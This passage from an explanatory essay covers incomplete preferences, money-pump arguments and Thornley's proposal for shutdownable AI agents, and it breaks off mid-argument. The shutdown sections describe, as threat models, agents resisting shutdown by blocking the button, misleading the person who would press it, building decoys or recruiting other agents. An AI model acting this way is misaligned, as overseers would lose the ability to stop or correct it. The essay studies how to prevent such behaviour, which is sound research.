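Wentworth was one of those readers. A couple of months later, he wrote in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Petersen had redefined trammelling in a way that made the results useless. As he understood DSM, the agent somehow picks one of several permitted plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He concluded that the rule "just frontloads all the trammelling". He compared this to saying that an agent's preferences will become complete over time, but that this isn't trammelling because nobody knows in advance which complete preferences it will end up with.

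Wentworth didn't care whether the agent's preferences required an action or merely permitted it. If an AI picks a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stops people from pressing it, the fact that it could have picked a different plan is not reassuring.

Petersen agreed that DSM alone wouldn't make an AI safe to switch off, and that Thornley's proposal adds other requirements, but thought it still mattered which plans the agent permits at the start. If several are acceptable, the agent doesn't mind which of them it ends up with, so it has no reason to make one more likely at the expense of another, whereas if only one is acceptable, it has a reason to make that one more likely. We can't tell from the agent's actual choice which of these is true.

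Wentworth then realized that he had been thinking in terms of revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what an agent does. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes psychological preference as naturally incomplete and revealed preference as complete. Wentworth wanted an agent with a gap in its *revealed* preferences, and he suggested looking for such a gap by offering the agent chances to pay for a change.

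Suppose the egg's owner won't pay a cent to swap the egg for the album, or the album for the egg. The owner also won't pay a cent to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, or the reverse. But the owner will pay a cent to add a dollar to the egg. If the owner had a single ranking measured in money, the album's value would have to be within a cent of both the egg's value and the value of the egg plus a dollar. Those two values could then differ by at most two cents, but they differ by a dollar. No complete ranking explains this behaviour, so an observer could detect the gap in the owner's preferences from these choices.

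This is a better test than watching a single choice, but DSM doesn't guarantee an agent will pass. The rule permits the owner to pay a cent for the album if a cent is too little to close the gap. Wentworth said his main remaining question was whether a capable DSM agent could keep a revealed gap in a rich environment. If it could, he thought, the main interesting barrier to solving the shutdown problem would be gone. Petersen thought the limits on trammelling were a reason for optimism, but had not yet worked out how DSM would affect an agent that also met Thornley's other requirements.

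### A detour through the album

Another commenter challenged Petersen with the single-sweetening money pump, in which an agent can get the egg plus a dollar only by taking the album first. An agent that foresees this and avoids dominated strategies reliably chooses the album over the egg, even though it has a preferential gap between them.

The commenter thought this was a serious problem for anyone who hoped to use preference gaps to make AI systems safe. They hoped an agent would improve its situation within one class of outcomes and never try to move itself into another. But if moving to another class and back leads to something better, the agent will either do so or pass up a sure gain.

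Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar, and has no reason to make either more likely than the other. The commenter replied that the first choice was still forced.

Both were right about the example. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between the egg and the album would also have to choose the album first, so the forced choice isn't evidence of a hidden preference for albums. But the choice may still be harmful, depending on what the intermediate step is. If the album stands for a period when the AI has pretended to be switched off, its operators will care about that period even if the AI cares only about the final outcome. A designer who wants to prevent such steps has to give the agent preferences about the steps it takes as well as the outcome.

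### Predicting the next choice

When a reader asked for a case in which no complete preferences could represent the agent, Petersen proposed testing whether complete or incomplete preferences better predict its choices. In the example, the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between any A-type option and any B-type option.

| Menu | Agent with gaps | Complete ranking with A+ equal to B |
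|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ or B |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | B+ for certain |

Treating A+ and B as equally good fits the agent's choices on the first menu but not on the second. If A+ were only as good as B, then B+ would be better than A+ and the agent would always take B+, but it sometimes takes A+.

No other complete ranking works either. It would have to rank A+ equal to B to fit the first menu, and equal to B+ to fit the second. B and B+ would then be equal, but the agent prefers B+. *Why Not Subagents?* could not treat a lack of preference between pizzas as indifference because of the same contradiction.

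The commenter asked whether the agent was supposed to face these menus one after the other. If so, its preferences might be about combinations of things, and its behaviour might not show incompleteness. Petersen responded with a second example, in which the agent makes two choices and keeps both results. Suppose the owner first picks a plain egg or an album plus a dollar, and then picks an egg plus a dollar or a plain album:

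| First choice | Second choice | Result | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg plus $1 | Two eggs and $1 | Yes |
| Egg | Album | An egg and an album | No |
| Album plus $1 | Egg plus $1 | An egg, an album and $2 | Yes |
| Album plus $1 | Album | Two albums and $1 | Yes |

The second row is unacceptable because the third gives the same two items and two dollars more. The other three rows are acceptable to an agent with preference gaps. Suppose we model the owner as indifferent between the plain egg and the album plus a dollar. Then the egg, with or without an extra dollar, must be better than the plain album. This model predicts that the owner would never choose the two albums, but an owner with gaps might.

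The commenter accepted that incomplete preferences help predict what an agent will do, but designers want them in order to get safer behaviour. If some agent with complete preferences could have made the same choices, the commenter wrote, "let's just build that complete agent". For example, someone who simply loves albums would also have taken the two albums. In a separate discussion, another critic argued that any capable agent with incomplete preferences has a similarly powerful counterpart with complete preferences, and that the counterpart will often be simpler and more natural.

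This is the best form of the behavioural objection, because it only has to match what the agent actually did. But a designer also has to care about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A mule that loves water might walk to the bucket just as the undecided mule does, but if someone blocked its way, it might kick down the fence even with hay within reach, whereas the undecided mule can take the hay. If the purpose of a gap is to stop an agent from fighting over which outcome it gets, an agent with complete preferences is not a substitute just because it happens to take the same path.

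Telling the two apart from a limited record is harder. As Petersen pointed out, we can't infer a preference from one choice, and under uncertainty the agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, found that without completeness, checking whether choices fit the theory becomes computationally hard and may require infinite data. An AI's developers can at least give many copies of it the same choice, which nobody can do with a person.

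### Many utility functions, or one at random

Petersen's theorems represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only when all the functions agree. The economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that rationality doesn't require completeness, gave the example of someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed. This person can't say exactly where their preference changes.

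Let coffee be worth 0 and tea 1. The first lottery is then worth 0.25 and the second 0.75, so cocoa can be worth anything in between. Each value gives a different utility function that fits what the person has told us. Some of these functions give cocoa a higher value than an even chance of coffee or tea, and others give it a lower one, so the person has a gap in their preferences between the two.

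Petersen and Wentworth disagreed about how many functions the set needs. There are five complete rankings of the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album in which the extra dollar is an improvement. The album can come first, tie with the egg plus a dollar, fall between the two egg options, tie with the plain egg, or come last. Petersen's framework includes all five. Wentworth thought this was overkill, and two are enough for these preferences, one with the album first and one with it last.

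An agent with a set of utility functions can, oddly, prefer a gamble to an option without preferring any of the gamble's outcomes to that option. Suppose the owner cares about beauty and sentiment and gives sentiment a weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with beauty getting the rest. The egg scores 10 for beauty and 0 for sentiment, the album scores 0 and 10, and a painting scores 4 on both. The egg and the album are each worth between 3 and 7, depending on the weight, and the painting is always worth 4. The owner therefore prefers neither the egg nor the album to the painting. But a coin toss between the egg and the album is worth 5 at every weight, so the owner prefers the coin toss to the painting.

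*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom that rules this out. Under the axiom, an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with independence if the agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests giving up independence. Anyone who finds the coin toss example unacceptable therefore has a reason to look for another model of incomplete preferences.

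People also disagreed about what a set of utility functions implies for behaviour. In a June 2024 forum discussion about what coherence arguments prove about how agents behave, someone claimed that any agent with incomplete preferences either falls for a money pump or acts exactly as if it followed one of its utility functions. Someone replied that this constrains the agent only modestly when it has many utility functions, because they may recommend very different actions.

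The claim resembles the earlier conjecture that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it drew a utility function at random before the game began and then stuck to it. When there are no chance events, the conjecture holds for any single run that ends in an outcome that no available alternative beats, because we can always put that outcome at the top of a complete ranking of the available outcomes without reversing any of the agent's preferences.

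This can fail when there are chance events. DSM can permit the owner to swap the egg for the album and then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, as it did when the chance of that second offer was 50%. No expected utility maximizer that prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar would do this. It would accept the second offer only if the egg minus a dollar were at least as good as the album, but then the egg would be better than both, and it would have kept the egg.

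The exception disappears if the owner considers tossing a coin between keeping the egg and permanently swapping it, since DSM then forbids the original plan. If the agent can randomize among all its plans, any plan that DSM permits maximizes some weighted average of the agent's utility functions. So an agent with gaps in its preferences looks more like an expected utility maximizer when it considers more of its options.

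## What have philosophy journals concluded about the argument from exploitation?

Philosophers who have examined the argument directly have mostly rejected it, but they disagree about where it fails. In the fullest treatment, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Bales (2023) argues that every step is false in its usual form, but he suspects that Thornley is wrong about completeness. Later papers have attacked or refined Gustafsson's case for completeness, and Gustafsson has continued to defend it.

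Thornley wrote his February 2023 post during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that wanted academic philosophers to clear up conceptual confusions in AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records a grant of $1,433,000 that month for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. CAIS listed Thornley's post as a draft in the fellowship's news, and in June it called for papers for a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The issue's editors were the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS and had helped Thornley post his piece.

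The submission deadline was 1 November, but the first paper, by Adam Bales, was online by 5 August and appeared in print in 2025. Thornley had already mentioned Bales's work to his commenters, and Bales cites the post and thanks Thornley in the acknowledgements. In *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?*, one of the editors told forum readers that the paper dealt with questions they had often discussed.

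### Three premises

Bales doesn't look for a single coherence theorem. He starts from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and asks whether money pumps can supply its axioms. His version of the argument has three premises:

- **Exploitability.** For each of the four axioms, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss.
- **Avoidance.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least roughly as capable as people at cognitive tasks, will not be exploitable in this way.
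- **Informativeness.** Knowing that AGI will act as if it maximizes expected utility helps us make useful predictions about what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms and so act like an expected utility maximizer. The argument also includes informativeness because an accurate model is of little use if it doesn't predict anything.

### A penny to avoid any risk

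Bales rejects the argument from exploitation because of the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires the agent to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. But some agents might never take the gamble. For example, if A is an ordinary day, B is the same day with a $10 fine, and C is death, an agent might rather pay the fine than accept any risk of death.

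We can use these preferences to get the agent to pay for very little:

1. The agent prefers A to B and B to C.
2. It prefers B to every gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, for any p below 1.
3. Some outcome A- is slightly worse than A but still better than B. Here it could be an ordinary day on which the agent loses a penny.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers A- to every one of those gambles.

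So the agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, and the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion or one in a trillion. An expected utility maximizer would not pay if the risk were small enough. If it considered death as bad as losing $1 million, it would pay a penny only to remove a risk greater than one in 100 million. A higher finite figure would lower that threshold but not eliminate it.

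The agent's behaviour may look foolish, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the agent might have died if it had kept its penny. Bales calls the agent "quasi-exploitable" and observes that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity, even though *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses the axiom at length.

He could have made a stronger claim, because no such pump can exist. The hospital administrator who always puts lives ahead of costs violates only continuity. The administrator can still rank all the available plans, follow the best one, and never later prefer to abandon it, so no finite series of offers can guarantee a loss for someone who chooses this way.

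Bales considers three ways to repair the argument. One is to claim that AGI will avoid quasi-exploitation too. He doubts this, because an AGI designed to reduce suffering might reasonably consider infinite suffering infinitely bad and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. Nor could someone easily get £100 from it by promising infinite benefits, because it would have to consider whether the person was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same cause elsewhere.

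Another repair is to drop continuity and use a more general mathematical model, but we may be able to infer less about what AGI will do from a model with fewer axioms. Bales is more hopeful about keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. Scientists often use models that they know to be slightly wrong, and a model that assumes continuity might still be accurate enough.

### Bales and Thornley on completeness

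Bales singles out continuity, and so accepts that exploitability arguments exist for the other three axioms, including completeness. He explains in a note that he wants to model how AGI will behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether AGI will actually make decisions by maximizing expected utility. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his own purpose, though he says he can't do the issue justice there.

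This doesn't fully explain the disagreement. EJT attacked the conclusion that advanced agents will be *representable* as expected utility maximizers, which is also a claim about behaviour. Bales defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another, and repeated choices between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can reveal that an agent has no such disposition either way. Bales's suspicion is more plausible for a single series of trades, in which an agent that follows Thornley's policy usually looks as if its preferences are complete.

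Gustafsson's other money pumps assume completeness, so if Thornley is right, the argument from exploitation fails to support any of the four axioms, not just completeness. Bales thinks some combination of his repairs, with modifications, could still work. A 2020 paper by David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas gives a formal model that requires neither completeness nor continuity, but that model would constrain our predictions even less.

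### Would development remove exploitable preferences?

The argument that AGI will avoid being exploited is that an enormous amount of work will go into making it. Developers will try to make their systems more capable, the market will favour the best ones, and AI will help improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these efforts and pressures should make AGI less exploitable.

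Bales begins with what he admits are "handwavey" reasons for doubt. One is that successful companies often let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A board of three directors that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences even if no director does. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Alice and Carol prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority voting, so either the risk of exploitation costs them little or voting has benefits that make up for it. Democracies can have the same problem when governments with different preferences succeed one another.

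Intelligence may not make an agent's preferences more consistent. Some research suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory than humans do. An agent that notices more distinctions can have more complicated preferences, which gives it more chances to be inconsistent.

These examples show that an organization can do well with an exploitable way of making decisions. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because directors who notice that their votes keep returning to the same options can stop voting, and nobody has tuned a company board as intensively as developers tune an AI system.

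Bales argues mainly by comparing what an AGI would gain and lose by making its preferences consistent. Exploitable preferences do little harm unless someone knows about them, wants to take advantage of them, and is able to. For example, an AGI might have circular preferences about a rare mineral, but only someone with access to the mineral could profit from them. An AGI that satisfied all four axioms could still lose money to a fraudster, to someone who threatened it, or to an investor who understood the stock market better. So an AGI might gain more from learning about finance than from making its preferences consistent.

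Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent can compute less by describing the world more coarsely, but then it may miss details that matter. Bales therefore thinks AGI might at most approximate an expected utility maximizer.

The most surprising drawback he identifies arises when an AGI designs its own successor. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it removes the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the AGI prefers C. This gives a self-improving machine a reason to leave its exploitable preferences alone, whereas Omohundro expected such machines to repair theirs.

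The reason is not decisive, because the AGI also has to consider how much it would lose by going round the circle itself. The reason also doesn't apply to preferential gaps. If the AGI has a gap between the egg and the album, and its successor prefers the egg, the successor might pay a dollar to swap the album for it. But the AGI has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so the swap does no harm by the AGI's standards.

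Bales reaches the weaker conclusion that development will push AGI towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations that it is likely to face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to Grace's view that coherence exerts a force of unknown strength. It is much easier to believe than the original premise, but it allows an AGI to keep gaps that rarely lead to losses.

A reader of *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* suggested another way to rescue part of the argument. If you can't find a way to exploit an AI, your best model of it may be a utility maximizer, even if the AI is a complicated and flawed process. Similarly, a poor chess player's best way to predict an above-average player may be to expect high-scoring moves. This works in chess because we already know what counts as a good move, whereas we would first have to find out what an AGI was trying to achieve.

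### What would the prediction tell us?

Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so Bales concludes that we learn nothing about an AGI from being told only that it maximizes one. We also need to know something about its utility function, and about its beliefs, because strange enough beliefs can make almost any action look sensible.

We might learn about AGI's goals by studying current AI systems, if AGI descends from them. We might also expect its utility function to be fairly simple, since simple functions are easier to compute. AGI may have "broadly-scoped" goals, which apply over long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy fully. Omohundro's chess robot has such a goal if it values every game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An AI that wants to win one game this afternoon has much less reason to survive and acquire resources.

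We predict that the chess robot will seek resources mostly because of what we assumed about its goals. Bales therefore suggests that we may learn more by asking which goals AGI will have than by asking whether it fits the axioms exactly. He would keep expected utility theory as one model alongside game theory and less formal ideas about goals.

### Replies to the case for completeness

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use Thornley's and Petersen's work against Gustafsson's claim that rationality requires completeness. Thornley took no position on that claim, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go "one step further". They argue that if an agent can protect itself by remembering what it turned down, there is strong reason to doubt decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still available matter.

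This doesn't answer Gustafsson's point that nothing makes it irrational to abandon such a policy later. A designer has good reason to build the policy in because it is useful, but a philosopher who accepts separability will want a further argument.

They also report that many decision theorists already accept that rational preferences can be incomplete, as long as someone could fill in the gaps consistently. Like Bales, they stress the limits of computation. An agent can work out in a reasonable time what the axioms require for some simple classes of utility function, but for a large class of others it can only approximate.

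If rationality doesn't require completeness, designers have more options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine an assistant that earns rewards for carrying out its current instructions. If it adds up its rewards over time, it has an incentive to talk its user into giving easier instructions. They propose an assistant with complete preferences about how to carry out any series of instructions, but with gaps between outcomes that involve different series. It would try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it got. They adapt the idea from Thornley's work on shutdown and admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

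*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect data on human values by making people choose between two alternatives, without letting them answer that they can't compare the two. These forced choices can make a rational person look irrational, and may push an AI towards complete preferences even if nobody tries to exploit it.

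Gustafsson still defends completeness, and his paper "A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness" is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, which is also due to publish Petersen's defence of choice without completeness. But Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in a note to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences.

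Philosophers call the sweetening test the small improvement argument. In another *Theory and Decision* paper, *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which conditions of rationality the test needs to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete.

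Suppose, for example, that someone has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg plus a dollar, but prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg. If their preferences are transitive, they must have a preferential gap. If not, they could be indifferent in both cases, and their preferences would be complete but form a circle that a trader could exploit. Anyone who finds this pattern in an AI system therefore has to rule out intransitivity before calling it a preferential gap.

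### Gambles between things you can't compare

Francis and Gustafsson doubt that preferential gaps are rational, but they ask what follows if they are. Consider two gambles on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened gamble | Album plus $1 | Egg plus $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives you the same chance of each item, plus a dollar. A principle called stochastic dominance therefore requires you to prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, you will have no preference between the two outcomes. On heads, for example, the sweetened gamble gives you the album plus a dollar, and the other gives you the egg. Under a rival principle, statewise maximality, you need not prefer either gamble.

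The choice between these principles affects what counts as exploitation. Suppose you take the sweetened gamble, and a trader then offers to swap whatever you win for the other item without the dollar. Your preferences permit the swap whichever item you win. But if you plan to accept in either case, you have in effect chosen the plain gamble. This plan wastes a dollar according to stochastic dominance, but statewise maximality permits it. Petersen's rule forbids it, because all your utility functions rank the sweetened gamble higher.

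Francis and Gustafsson argue for stochastic dominance by first showing that you shouldn't care which side of the coin goes with which item. They start with an easier comparison. The egg is better than nothing in every respect, so you should be indifferent between getting the egg on heads and nothing on tails, and getting nothing on heads and the egg on tails. The same goes for the album and nothing. Now take three equally likely states:

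| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Egg | Album | Nothing |
| G2 | Nothing | Album | Egg |
| G3 | Album | Nothing | Egg |
| G4 | Album | Egg | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping the state where you get one of the items with the state where you get nothing. You should therefore be indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 differ only by swapping the egg and the album in the first two states. Setting aside the third state, where both give you nothing, you should be indifferent about which item you get in which of the first two states.

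You should then be indifferent between the plain gamble and a second gamble that gives the album on heads and the egg on tails. The sweetened gamble is a dollar better than the second gamble whether the coin lands heads or tails, so you should prefer it to both.

Someone could object that the argument assumes most of its conclusion, because its starting point already resembles stochastic dominance. The reply is that the starting point covers only outcomes that anyone can compare, such as getting an egg and getting nothing. Rejecting it would mean giving up nearly all reasoning about chances.

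The argument's reliance on transitivity is a more serious problem. Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are rational, though they still find it more compelling than statewise maximality. But an agent with gaps would need some reason besides Gustafsson's money pumps to accept transitivity.

They also reject the axiom from *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that you can prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Suppose one job offers $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. You might reasonably prefer the first job because it is better on average in both respects, even if you can't rank it against either outcome of the gamble. If they are right, the axiom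 gives agents with incomplete preferences no reason to abandon independence.

### Are language models exploitable by design?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a manuscript that cites both Bales and Thornley, argues that large language models are exploitable because of how they work. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The system then either outputs the likeliest word or picks one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model, in separate conversations, to choose between pairs of options, and its answers reflect these probabilities for different rankings:

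| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The boardroom problem also arises with probabilities instead of votes. The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will choose in a circle and may pay a small amount at every step.

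Goldstein finds the same fault in the models' bets. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model considers three sets of probabilities:

| Chance that this set is right | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for A, 40% for B, and 30% for "A or B". At those prices, the model will buy a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three sets of answers and give 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

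The paper's title claims more than its argument shows. If one ranking has a probability above one half, the most likely answer to every question agrees with that ranking, so the answers don't form a cycle. Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty, but this describes only how training usually turns out, and a model might still be quite certain about the choices that matter most. A model that answers at random is harder to defend, because any uncertainty about the ranking can lead to inconsistent answers.

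Random answers can also look just like a preferential gap. Suppose a model draws each answer from one of two rankings, one that puts the album above every version of the egg and one that puts it below them all. Its choices between eggs and albums will vary as if it had a gap, and a trader could use the single-souring money pump on it across separate conversations.

Goldstein recognizes that a single conversation is different, because the model can see its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them. He compares this to resolute choice. The record of the conversation would also give the model the memory it needs to follow Thornley's policy.

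He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI, and that shorter conversations might be safer because they give the AI less chance to develop stable preferences. Money pumps would be an unreliable defence, because an AI that controls enough money to be worth taking will probably keep a record of its trades, which it can use to refuse the trade that would complete the pump.

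## Can incomplete preferences make an agent willing to be shut down?

Thornley has proved that incomplete preferences can make an agent willing to be shut down if the agent also meets some further conditions. His 2023 entry to a contest called the AI Alignment Awards proposed giving AI systems preferential gaps so that they would not resist shutdown. The dispute about exploitation mattered in practice because, if capable agents had to close their gaps to avoid losing out, no such system would stay safe for long. Besides the gaps, the proposal needs a principle for choosing under uncertainty, and the most serious objections are to that principle.

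### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong posed the shutdown problem in 2015. Thornley's version, in the journal article *The Shutdown Problem* (published online in June 2024), is to design an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

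Meeting two of these requirements is much easier than meeting all three. A program that does nothing meets the first two. A chess robot that obeys its button but lets nobody near the button meets the first and third. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post that came out of discussions with Petersen, describes the agent as having one goal while the button is unpressed and another after someone presses it. The designer has to stop the agent from caring which goal it ends up with.

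Thornley thinks developers should try training the agent never to interfere with the shutdown button, but he doesn't trust the result. The agent might learn not to block the button but still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy button, or get another agent to do the blocking. Nobody understands these systems well enough to tell whether an agent has learned a general aversion to interfering or only aversions to specific kinds of interference. The aversion might also be too weak to hold when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity.

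### Three theorems

Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower the chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, at no cost. Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably lower the chance, and an agent that prefers what happens if someone presses it will reliably raise the chance. The theorem has six conditions:

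- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
- It doesn't mind probability moving between outcomes it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Completeness isn't one of the First Theorem's conditions, so the theorem allows for an agent that has no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that an agent will rarely lack a preference if its preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on what else is available. Any lack of preference must then be a tie, and the slightest improvement to either option would break it.

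Thornley's example is an agent that can have a short life or a long one and discover from zero to five facts in either. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In most situations it will therefore care whether someone presses the button.

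The Third Theorem is about what an agent will give up to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose the agent can discover 50 facts today and then shut down, or spend today preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts tomorrow. If it were going to run on both days anyway, a reasonably patient agent would prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Suppose it is also indifferent between being off tomorrow and being on but discovering nothing. By transitivity, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

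Compensating the agent for shutdown doesn't solve the problem. Suppose its designers make a shutdown tomorrow worth exactly as much to it as discovering 20 facts. If it expects to discover 30 facts tomorrow, it will give up as many as nine of today's facts to keep the button unpressed, and if it expects to discover only 10, it will give up as many to get someone to press it. It leaves the button alone only if it expects to discover about 20.

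The theorem requires the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available. The agent must also be indifferent between lives in which it achieves the same things at each step and shuts down at the same time. Whenever such an agent would give up a little now for more later, it will also accept a loss now either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept, which is awkward because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

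Armstrong had proposed adjusting the compensation automatically so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Such an agent acts as if it were certain that it would never be shut down. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working, and it will make long-term investments even if it will almost certainly be shut down before they yield a return.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the First Theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request can similarly change an AI's behaviour, both because it is evidence that carrying on might be catastrophic and because an AI that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Such an AI violates the theorem's third condition.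 Thornley argues that it will be hard to make AI systems that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what we want without being a threat to our lives, as the dog does.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that an AI would ignore an urgent warning. But an agent that wants only paperclips would have no reason to drop its plans after learning from the warning that people dislike them. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents like this, for cases where attempts to give them better values have failed.

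### Gaps between lives of different lengths

The Second and Third Theorems assume completeness, so Thornley gives it up. A trajectory is a whole possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. In Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the central condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
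- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four in a life of a given length, but it would have no preference between the short life and the long one in any of the 36 pairs. Adding enough money to either the Fabergé egg or the wedding album would presumably make someone prefer that option, but under POST, no number of extra facts would make the agent prefer a short life to a long one or a long life to a short one.

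The paper defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This rules out Wentworth's reading, on which an agent without a preference keeps what it has. The definition also suggests a way to train the agent. Thornley had set out this method in a February 2024 forum post, also called *The Shutdown Problem*. The agent gets less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. It can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them and has to choose at random. Thornley and four coauthors tried this on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

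Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values because it is simple and doesn't depend on what people want. One objection is that an agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be useless. He answers that a capable deployed agent never chooses between lives of known length. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, so a competent agent will treat every length as possible whatever it does. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of early shutdown and not resisting might mean a 99% chance, but both are gambles over the same lengths, and POST doesn't determine how to choose between such gambles.

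### Refusing to pay for a longer life

The principle that does is called Neutrality. When two gambles give some probability to all the same lengths, the agent always chooses the first if it likes it at least as much as the second given each length, and more given at least one. In Thornley's example, an agent wants only paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to be running at the second, when it will make two.

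| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time. Although its only goal is still paperclips, it allows shutdown because that option is better in both columns.

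Thornley derives Neutrality from a principle about paying to change the odds. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to make one of them more likely. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has no preference between gambles that have no lengths in common. (This follows from POST and three further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet.)
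2. An agent with no preference between the possible results of a gamble prefers not to pay to shift probability between them.
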